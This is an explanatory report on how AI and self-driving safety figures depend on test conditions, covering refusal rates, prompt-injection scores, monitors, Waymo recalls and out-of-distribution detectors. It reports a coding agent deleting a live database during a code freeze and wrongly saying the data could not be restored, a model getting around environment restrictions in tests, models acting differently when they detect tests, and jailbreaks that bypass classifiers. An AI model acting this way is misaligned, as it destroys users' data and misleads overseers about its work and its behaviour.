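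Another part, called "factors", is closer to a vehicle's ODD. The developer lists the groups of people, instruments (such as the camera) and surroundings (such as the lighting) that could affect performance, and should then report results separately for each relevant factor. A card filled in this way would give a reader both the operating envelope and the evidence for each part of it.

In a 2024 paper, Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. About three-quarters of the cards described how the developer trained the model, but fewer than one in five had anything in the limitations section, and the evaluation section was left empty just as often. Many of the cards belong to small hobby projects, so the results are weak evidence about the largest companies' cards.

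The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, covers the large companies. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the drop does not reflect only changes in the same companies' behavior.

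Disclosure is thinner for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents and found agent-specific system cards for only four. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and the index found no information about outside testing for 23. Some of these agents run on a model that has its own card, but a card for a model that answers questions in a chat window is weak evidence about the same model with access to someone's email.

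Both indexes measure whether a developer disclosed something, so a developer can score well even if it prints a safety percentage far from where it describes the test conditions.

### Refusal rates of 2% and 100% for one model

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of the model's biological risks in the weeks before its release. In one test, an agent is asked to help evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders, and a safe model should refuse.

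The model is trained to refuse such requests, and separate programs called classifiers block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio tested several configurations, including a "railfree" one with neither safeguard.

| Configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Early version, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Production safeguards on (three configurations) | 100% |
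| Railfree | 0% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test with the classifiers off, so the 2.1% refusal rate was a surprise. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version within about a week. The production figure was 100% both before and after the repair, so it did not show that the model itself had almost stopped refusing.

The relevant figure depends on the user. Most customers use the model with the classifiers on. SecureBio points out that an attacker could get past the classifiers with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and that a company can switch them off for customers it trusts. In both cases, only the inner layer is left.

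The 2.1% also depends on how refusals were counted. In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and went on helping, and these replies did not count as refusals. The substitution lowers the immediate risk, but SecureBio notes that a user could apply the same advice to a harmful sequence.

A score of 100% means the test found no failures, so the rule of three applies. If the test contained 100 independent requests, the result would be compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 97% on requests of the same kind. It would not cover requests that someone has reworded many times to defeat the safeguards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of the same release, in which the company reports that it adjusted the model's refusal boundaries after the model's resistance to jailbreaks had worsened.

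SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its capability scores and says so directly below the results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. Excluding refusals is the right choice for judging danger, because the model would still have the knowledge if its safeguards failed. But a virologist who wants to know how often the product will help also needs to know what share of questions it refuses. If the model refused a fifth of the questions and got 61% of the others right, the virologist would receive correct answers to about 49% of all the questions.

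### Resistance to prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something a model reads, such as a web page or an email, in the hope that the model will obey it. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol for paying users of ChatGPT and GPT-6 Luna for free ones. 鲍 (Bao), in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on their system card, gives these results:

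| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness in ranking instructions by authority (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| Indirect prompt injection (higher is better) | 97.13% | 95.80% |
| Got around restrictions in a test of respect for warnings (lower is better) | 28% | 15.9% |

The impressive result in the first row concerns only whether the model follows a higher-ranking instruction when a lower-ranking one conflicts with it. In the third test, Sol got around the restrictions of its environment in more than a quarter of cases. Sol is better than the other model on the first two tests and clearly worse on the third, so no single number could rank them for safety.

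#### How many attempts the attacker gets

If the 97.13% score is the share of attacks that the model resists, about one attack in 35 succeeds. An agent that met 24 such attacks, all independent, would have about an even chance of obeying at least one. Real attacks are not independent, because an attacker who finds one that works will reuse it. Many ordinary injections are also clumsier than those in the test. The calculation still shows why a resistance figure should come with an attack budget, meaning the number of attempts or the amount of computing the attacker may use. OpenAI did compare its models at a range of budgets for multi-turn jailbreaks, and both new models resisted better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget.

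OpenAI used its automated attack method, GPT-Red, both to test the models against injections and to train them to resist such attacks. Training against realistic attacks is sensible, but if the training and test attacks were similar, the score partly measures how well the models learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. An attacker using different methods might succeed more often.

#### Settings and safeguards

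The results in the last row come from runs at maximum reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model work longer before it answers. These runs also lacked the system-level controls that the finished product has. The 28% is therefore likely higher than the rate customers would see.

The models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and have sometimes mistaken a test's obstacles for a prompt injection attack. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score may overstate or understate its performance in ordinary use.

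OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) puts jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection and respect for warnings under separate headings, each with its own link. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is arranged the same way. This arrangement suits a long document, but a reader who follows a link to one result can easily miss a qualification under another heading.

#### Which prompts remain in the test

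OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.2 is a good example of reporting test conditions alongside results. It says that the prompt injection test used "known" attacks, so it makes no claim about new ones. For the jailbreak test, OpenAI removed the prompts that all its models, including the old GPT-4o, consistently handled safely.

Excluding prompts that every model handles safely makes a new model look worse. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 600 of which every model handles safely, and a new model fails on 20 of the rest. Its score is 98% on the full set and 95% on the filtered one. The filtered score is better for comparing models, since the easy prompts would hide the differences. But it can't be compared with a competitor's score on the full set, and neither score estimates how often the model fails with ordinary users, who seldom attempt jailbreaks.

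### The grader as a condition

When a safety test produces thousands of replies, another AI model usually grades them for safety, and it makes mistakes. For GPT-5.2's faster version, OpenAI traced part of a drop in the jailbreak score to grader errors and the rest to a real decline on some illicit requests. A reader with only the score would have attributed the whole drop to the model.

A weaker grader can also make a model look safer. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Astra received roughly half as many flags as the earlier Sol model for serious misaligned behavior, meaning behavior at odds with what its developer or user wants. But OpenAI's safety overview for Astra also reports that the model's monitorability had decreased, meaning its misbehavior is harder to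 detect from its reasoning and actions.

The ratio of flags between two models equals the ratio of their misbehavior only if the monitor works equally well on both. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's serious misbehavior but only 40% of its successor's, the successor will receive half as many flags even if both misbehave equally often. Nothing suggests that Astra's monitorability fell by that much, and the improvement is probably at least partly real. The result also depends on the tasks, which came from OpenAI's own staff, who may ask for different things than customers do.

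### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic releases some of its models under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains that they are two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

When Anthropic launched the first pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, similar to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8. It added that Fable 5's level "will be similar" because the two share an underlying model. Anthropic is open about this inference, and the inference is reasonable for behavior that comes from the model itself, such as deceiving a user. But the assessment also covered cooperation with misuse, which Fable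 5's additional safeguards should reduce, so Mythos 5's result might understate Fable 5's safety in that area.

The inference doesn't extend to every answer a Fable customer receives. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the November version, safeguards automatically send many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. A biology teacher who asks Fable 5.2 a harmless question may therefore get an answer from a different model. Suppose Fable answers 90% of such questions correctly, the substitute answers 80% correctly, and three in ten questions go to the substitute. The teacher will then get correct answers 87% of the time, and a safety result for Fable alone would not cover the 30% of questions that the substitute answers.

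Cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared on June 9, and two days later the company listed corrections to it. Anthropic changed the label on figures in three sections from "Mythos" to "Fable", and corrected the effort setting at which Fable had performed best in one business simulation from "max" to "high". It also revised its account of some safeguards. The listed label and setting changes left the scores the same but changed what they referred to. Anyone who quotes a system card should therefore give the version's date as well as the model's name, which Anthropic's public list of corrections makes possible.

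The next table lists the conditions stated with three of these safety claims in SecureBio's post, the Chinese news report and Anthropic's announcement, where readers are likely to see the claims. A dash means that the condition does not appear with the claim. SecureBio's technical report and the companies' model cards describe the methods in more detail.

| Condition | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% refusal | GPT-6 Sol: 97.13% on prompt injection | Claude Fable 5: alignment similar to Mythos 5 |
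|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Updated pre-release version | October release | Tested on Mythos 5 |
| Safeguards | Results with classifiers on and off | — | Separate for each product |
| Tools | Works as an agent | — | — |
| Attacks | Requests in one benchmark | Automated, with GPT-Red | — |
| Attack budget | — | — | — |
| Grader | — | — | Automated |
| Language | — | — | — |
| Length of conversation | — | — | — |

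Language and conversation length are the easiest conditions to overlook because a short exchange in English seems like the default. A company that offers customer service in Thai, with conversations of fifty turns, should check the full documents for both conditions before relying on any of these results.

### The task mix behind a 46% success rate

A figure can come with a clear condition and still average over very different tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, and that the time bands are based on estimates of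 human effort.

Success rates differ much more by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. These two rates aren't labeled as covering only tasks of two to four hours, so they can't be combined to reproduce the 46%. They do show how much a team's mix of tasks affects the success rate it can expect. A team whose tasks were 80% monitoring and 20% serving code could expect about 68% success, compared with about 36% for a team with the opposite mix.

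The overall success rate can also rise because the mix of tasks changes. If agents kept these two success rates while monitoring grew from a fifth to half of their work, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 52%. The Rundown AI, in its coverage of OpenAI's previous report in September, noted that agents were being used more for monitoring and troubleshooting. But a shift of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole rise since March. The overall rate then was 23%, below even October's rate for serving code, so agents probably improved on at least some types of task.

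Researchers also decide which tasks to give an agent, much as drivers decide when to switch on a driver-assistance system. If researchers do the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong themselves, the agent's success rate will be higher than it would be on all research work. That rate could fall even as agents improve, because people who trust an agent more will give it harder tasks.

The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the rate by more than half. The report's success charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks are uncertain and agents succeed on 46% of the other 80. The true number of successes could then be anywhere from about 37 to 57.

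When people repeat the figure, they drop the time band first. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, states in its summary that agents now complete 46% of "multi-hour research jobs". Six-hour tasks are also multi-hour jobs, but the completion rate for that band was 35%. The article's headline gives the 79% and its summary mentions the failures on serving code, so readers still learn that results vary widely around the average.

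### Why a usage policy is not a validated envelope

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with its models. It doesn't record test evidence, so it is not an operating envelope, though it can resemble one because it sets limits that the company enforces.

A company may permit a use that nobody has tested, or forbid or restrict one because the model is too good at it. For example, a policy that doesn't mention tenancy law permits a charity to use a model to answer tenants' questions, even if nobody has tested the model on that country's law. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model as the most capable it has released for cybersecurity tasks. It planned to offer the earlier GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers first. The restriction was a response to how the model could be misused, so it doesn't suggest that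 the model is unreliable at such work.

Permissions also vary by user. Anthropic lets teams in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards on Fable 5.2. Approval changes what a team may do with the model, but it comes with no new test of how accurately the model does it. It may also make an existing result inapplicable, since a refusal rate measured with every safeguard on does not describe the product the approved team uses.

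A usage policy still has some bearing on reliability, because failures in a forbidden use become rare if the company blocks that use effectively.

### Khlaaf's operational design domain for AI systems

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that most audits of algorithms look at a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. Khlaaf proposes a more demanding kind of envelope for AI models, which adapts the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving and gives it five categories suited to AI.

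| Category | What an assessor records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people will use the system | Health, law, finance, journalism |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people the data describe | End users, data labelers, human reviewers |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise | Training data, source code, user interface |
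| Protected characteristics | Groups who could suffer more harm than others | Age, disability, language, race |
| Assets | What the organization could lose | Data, computing power, money |

The assessor first chooses an application and a level of detail, such as the product's specification or its code, then goes through the categories in combination and writes down the hazards each combination suggests. For every hazard, the assessor rates the severity and likelihood of the harm, adds safeguards, and rates it again, repeating this until no unacceptable risk remains.

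One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier that could label a cancer harmless because its training data included too few people with darker skin. The domain is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. Khlaaf's sample form lists the hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency. Average accuracy over all patients could easily conceal this hazard.

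#### Can a general-purpose model have a domain?

One objection to defining an operating domain for a general-purpose language model is that people use the same model to write poems, debug software and ask about chest pain, so any domain would be either enormous or arbitrary. Khlaaf accepts that a general model has too many applications for its risk to be assessed as a whole, and concludes that assessors should instead assess the risk of each intended use separately. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

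This answer is convincing for a company that builds a product for a known purpose. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims can name its users, its data and the people a mistake would hurt. The answer is harder to apply to a public chatbot, which its maker offers for almost any use. Khlaaf's list has 17 application domains and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 pairs before the assessor considers users, vectors or assets. A chatbot's maker could assess the most common and most dangerous uses, but would then have to admit that its safety figures do not cover the others.

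Khlaaf's categories also differ from a car's ODD in that they are mainly a way to search for hazards. A car may be able to detect rain and speed limits as it drives, whereas "finance" or "end user" names a setting in which many things could go wrong. The list includes language, but as a characteristic of people who might suffer discrimination. It has no entries for the length of a conversation or the number of attempts an attacker may make, although Khlaaf encourages organizations to add their own categories. An agent would need a more formal envelope to check whether it is within bounds while it works.

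The proposal doesn't supply the failure rates either. Khlaaf leaves the likelihood of each hazard to later research, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. The insurer could use a completed assessment to identify which groups of claimants to test separately, but would still have to run the tests.

Khlaaf also distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system meets its developer's intent, from safety, which concerns whether it harms anyone. A system can do what its developer intended and still cause harm, so a low level of misaligned behavior in a system card, such as Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, is evidence about only one source of harm. If a hospital used the model to summarize patient notes, the model could follow its instructions and deceive no one, yet still leave out an allergy.

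## Incidents at the edge of the tested conditions

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars entered freeway construction zones or closed lanes at least 24 times. Nobody reported a collision in these cases, so they add nothing to the company's published injury-crash rate. Reports of single incidents are poor evidence of how often a system fails, but unlike an average over millions of miles, they can describe how it fails.

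### Waymo's freeway record in 2026

Waymo's cars drove on California highways for years before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). A year later, the freeway service covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas in total, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives 15 metro areas. Both name the same five freeway markets.

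In Phoenix, one Waymo car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. According to the recall report Waymo later filed with NHTSA, the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

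On June 8 the company decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. It began installing new software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25, and finished the update on June 29. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one.

The problem came back in the fall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's November recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The November 9 incidents, on Route 101 near Burlingame, came three days after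 that update. On November 10, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

Potter gives November 5 for the Burlingame entries, which would put them before the update. The later date is more likely, because it comes from the recall documents and because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places the incident in the previous week.

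California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the company's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones, even after the corrective measures that followed the May incidents. The order became public on November 17, and Waymo said the same day that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. KQED reports that the order also covers testing. Waymo says it will keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, which would comply with the order if done outside California.

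Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), and Waymo had completed the software update for it on November 6.

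### Conditions that change inside the map

Software can easily check a map boundary by comparing the car's position with stored coordinates, and the result for a given position changes only when somebody edits the map. A lane closure, however, may last from ten at night to five in the morning while the map still shows a normal freeway. To respond correctly, the software has to detect the cones or signs, recognize that they close the lane, and prioritize the closure over its other objectives.

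| Incident | What the car did | Could a map have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix construction zones, April | Drove past signs for closed ramps | Yes, the closures were planned |
| Flooded road, April | Detected the water, slowed and drove on | Only as a risk, from the weather |
| Bay Area construction zones, May | Drove between cones | Yes, if someone had entered the closure |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November | Entered the lanes | Yes, if someone had entered the closure |
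| Police traffic break, November | Tried to pass the patrol cars | No |
| Officer directing traffic | Did not stay stopped after the officer was blocked from view | No |

These responses failed at different steps. In Phoenix, the software did not recognize the closures. For the Bay Area, Waymo's report gives a further possible cause, that the software wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, which better cone detection would not fix. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) recalled that the trouble started where "the lanes were kind of all merging".

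On April 20, an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, their software might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

At the hand-directed intersection, the car stopped following the officer's directions when something blocked its view of the officer, even though the directions still applied. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described an older defect in which cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In both cases, the car responded to the special condition but moved off before it ended.

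A police traffic break is harder still because it has no fixed location. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes patrol cars zigzagging slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to keep anyone from passing while crews clear debris or a crash ahead. The maneuver creates a temporary speed limit that isn't on any sign or map. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California and was confused at first, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

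Some of these conditions can be turned into map boundaries. Waymo's June remedy included changes to identify planned construction zones in advance. California's emergency no-entry notices set boundaries around public safety incidents, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* specifies that cars already inside such an area must leave. Both methods work only if somebody reports the closure in time, and a fixed zone poorly suits a traffic break that moves along the freeway.

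### Inside the envelope or outside it?

Whether a car in a closed lane has failed inside its operating envelope or left it depends on who reads the document. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which sets out the ODD that California approved, includes freeways and all rain, and mentions neither lane closures nor floods. Read literally, it puts a coned-off freeway lane inside. But it describes the roads as those "accessible" for ride-hailing and delivery, and a closed lane is not accessible to anybody, so one could also argue that the car had left the ODD. (The filing governs only California, though it describes the intended design of Waymo's cars in general terms.)

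Something went wrong whether the lane was inside or outside the ODD, so calling an incident like this an envelope exit doesn't excuse it. If the lane was inside, the car failed at something Waymo had said it could do. If it was outside, the car should have come to a safe stop, because Waymo states in the same filing that it designed the system to be able to reach a minimal risk condition when it meets conditions beyond its limits.

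The cars were more clearly outside the validated envelope. Waymo had driven on freeways for years, but whatever tests it had run on lane closures had not revealed these failures or led the company to fix them, so its evidence for that condition was too weak.

Waymo makes the first decision about how to classify an incident, and it has treated the two hazards differently. It handled the construction zones in June as a software defect to repair. Within a day of the flood, it changed what its report calls the "approved scope of operation" to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In its acknowledgement of the flood recall, NHTSA calls this change an interim remedy and asks for a description of the final one.

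Restricting service when and where flooding is likely won't keep Waymo's cars off every flooded road. Suppose the restricted times and places make up 3% of driving but contain 90% of the flooded roads the cars would otherwise meet. The restriction then prevents most of the encounters with little loss of service. The other 10% happen where nobody expected a flood, and until Waymo changes the software, a car there might still slow down and drive on.

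Regulators can overrule the company's classification, but they do not always act together. On August 14, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for its enlarged service area in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The cars had returned to freeways seven weeks earlier, and the DMV took them off again three months after the approval. The ODD's wording on road types had not changed since March 2025, so it did not reflect the two times Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the spring.

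### Incursions and the crash rate

A crash rate does not include incursions without a collision, however dangerous they were. The flooded car was empty, so there might have been no injury even if the water had carried it away. The collision at the hand-directed intersection counts toward the injury-crash rate only if it hurt someone. The data behind Waymo's 82% figure also end on June 30, before the October and November incidents.

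The DMV's order can therefore be justified even if the 82% reduction in injury crashes is accurate, because the reduction is measured against a human benchmark for surface streets and the order concerns a hazard to construction workers on freeways. Waymo responded to the November recalls partly by saying that its cars make roads safer, which may well be true but does not address closed lanes.

None of the 24 entries ended in a collision, which is some reassurance. Hogan thinks Waymo's cars are good enough at avoiding obstacles that the traffic-break incident would probably not have ended very badly. But 24 entries are too few to show that the risk is low. If the entries were independent, then by the reasoning behind the rule of three, this record would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per entry.

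The 24 incidents were probably not independent. Fifteen happened on three days: five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Cars that run the same software and meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so we learn little more from three cars at one set of cones than from one. A shared defect is also more dangerous than a mistake by one human driver, because a whole fleet can repeat it in an evening.

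Nobody can calculate a useful failure rate from the 24 incidents either, because Waymo doesn't publish its freeway mileage or the number of closures its cars pass. The cars entered about 1 in 80 closures if they met 2,000 over the period, but about 1 in 8,000 if they met 200,000. The count is also a minimum, since Waymo wrote in its June report that it restricted freeway driving after considering "these and other events". There is no obvious human benchmark, because drivers who stray into a closed lane and leave it without crashing seldom appear in any record.

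For the same reason, the incidents don't show whether the June software helped. The rates were similar, with 13 cases in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the fall, but they are hard to compare because each period begins and ends with an incident, Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring, and the number of freeway miles may have been very different.

The fall incidents do establish that the June remedy did not eliminate the problem, since even one recurrence would show that. A Waymo software update for school buses may be another example. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing lights, and that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

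### Tesla's Autopilot on roads it was not designed for

Waymo's software doesn't accept destinations outside its mapped area, but Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, long let drivers largely decide which roads to use it on. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla's manual recommended the steering feature for limited-access highways, which have no cross traffic. This highway had intersections, but the software let the driver use Autopilot there.

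The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, published its report on the crash in 2017. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA, which regulates carmakers, to develop a way to verify that those safeguards existed.

In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, in much the same way. The Tesla driver, who died, had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. The NTSB's 2020 report named the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking for such limits.

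Tesla told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to a level 2 system because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use the system. The argument has some basis, since the driver must supervise the car at that level, but SAE's definition of an ODD also covers level 2 systems. The argument also depends on drivers knowing the limits and watching the road, and the NTSB's crash investigations had found drivers who did not.

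NHTSA later acted on a different theory. It opened an investigation in 2021 after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The software update made alerts more prominent and added further checks for drivers who used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways. It did not confine the feature to those highways, although the NTSB had recommended doing so six years earlier.

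When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because updated cars had continued to crash and drivers could reverse some of the changes.

Tesla could have enforced its limit on road access type far more easily than Waymo can enforce one against unplanned lane closures, because access type is fixed and can be recorded on a map. Tesla's published crash rate includes any serious enough crash with Autopilot engaged, whatever the road, so use outside the stated limits can worsen that rate. Waymo's closed-lane incursions, however, leave its rate unchanged.

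### A coding agent during a code freeze

Software agents can also leave their assigned scope while they still have all the access they need. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes. He wrote on X that the agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

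When asked what had happened, the agent said it had run a database command without permission after some queries returned no data. That explanation may be inaccurate, because a language model's account of its own behavior can be invented after the fact. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded.

The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent's database credentials remained valid. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not change code. Both measures replace an instruction that the agent had to interpret with a restriction that the software enforces.

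Lemkin's case can't show how often agents break a code freeze, because nobody knows how many freezes they have obeyed. A test that scores an agent only on whether the finished program works would miss the failure, since an agent could delete a live database, restore it and still pass.

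## Experiments on whether AI systems recognise unfamiliar or out-of-scope inputs

Unlike investigators of single incidents, experimenters can measure how often a system keeps operating outside its envelope, because they choose the out-of-envelope inputs and can test thousands of them. Their experiments address three questions: whether an input is unlike the training data, whether it is outside the system's assigned purpose, and whether the model is likely to get it wrong.

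An input can be unfamiliar to an AI system without being out of scope, and vice versa. Suppose a bank builds a support chatbot on a general language model and tests it only in English, on its customers' usual questions.

| Request | Unlike the training data? | Outside the purpose? | Model likely wrong? | In the validated envelope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A school chemistry question | No | Yes | No | No |
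| A question about a fee introduced yesterday | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adding up fifty charges | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A routine balance question in Thai | No | No | No | No |

The Thai request gets three "no" answers, yet the bank has no evidence about how the chatbot handles it. A detector uses the input and the model's response, and neither shows what the bank has tested. Detectors can therefore give only indirect evidence that a request is outside the operating envelope.

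### How the main detectors work

#### Output confidence

A classifier gives each possible label a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual formula, called softmax, is

probability of label *k* = exp(score of *k*) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

The simplest detector flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability falls below a threshold. Selective classification also commonly uses this probability to decide when to decline a case.

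Low softmax confidence works as a test for unfamiliar inputs only if they make the model uncertain, and often they don't. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs gives a photograph a score of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Softmax converts these scores to a 98% probability of "cat". A photograph of an airplane that scored −1 for "cat" and −5 for "dog" would get the same probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores and has no option for "neither". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a detector based on this confidence measures doubt about which known label is right, not whether any known label applies. The detector can also raise false alarms, since an ordinary input may be ambiguous.

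#### Distance in the model's features

A neural network turns an input into a long list of numbers, its features, before choosing a label. A distance-based detector records the features of the training examples, finds the average for each class, and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest average. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how much the features normally vary:

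distance² = (**f** − **m**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**f** − **m**)

Here **f** is the new input's features, **m** is the class average and **S** describes how the features vary together. A difference of 3 counts for more in a feature that hardly varies than in one that varies widely.

The method assumes that the model has learned features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but training doesn't reward features that don't help with the model's own task. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's features grouped the dogs with the cats, and the detector's AUC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. In larger networks, using only the most informative features improved this detector's AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that best revealed one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at finding others,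 so a developer would have to know in advance what to look for.

#### Agreement between models or samples

Another approach is to get several answers and flag the input if the answers disagree. A developer can train several copies of a model from different random starting points, or run one model repeatedly with random parts of it switched off. With a language model, sampling several answers to the same question is enough.

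Disagreement between copies of a model reveals an unfamiliar input only if the copies make different mistakes. Copies trained on the same data can make the same ones, just as several Waymo cars with the same software entered the same closed lanes. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) notes earlier findings, confirmed by its own image experiments, that uncertainty estimates based on disagreement can become noticeably worse when the data change, which is when detection most depends on them.

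#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked threshold with one that has a mathematical guarantee. For multiple-choice questions with a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. The developer sets aside *n* questions with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. For each question, the developer calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right answer.
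3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 questions, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new question, the system lists every answer whose error score is no higher than that threshold.

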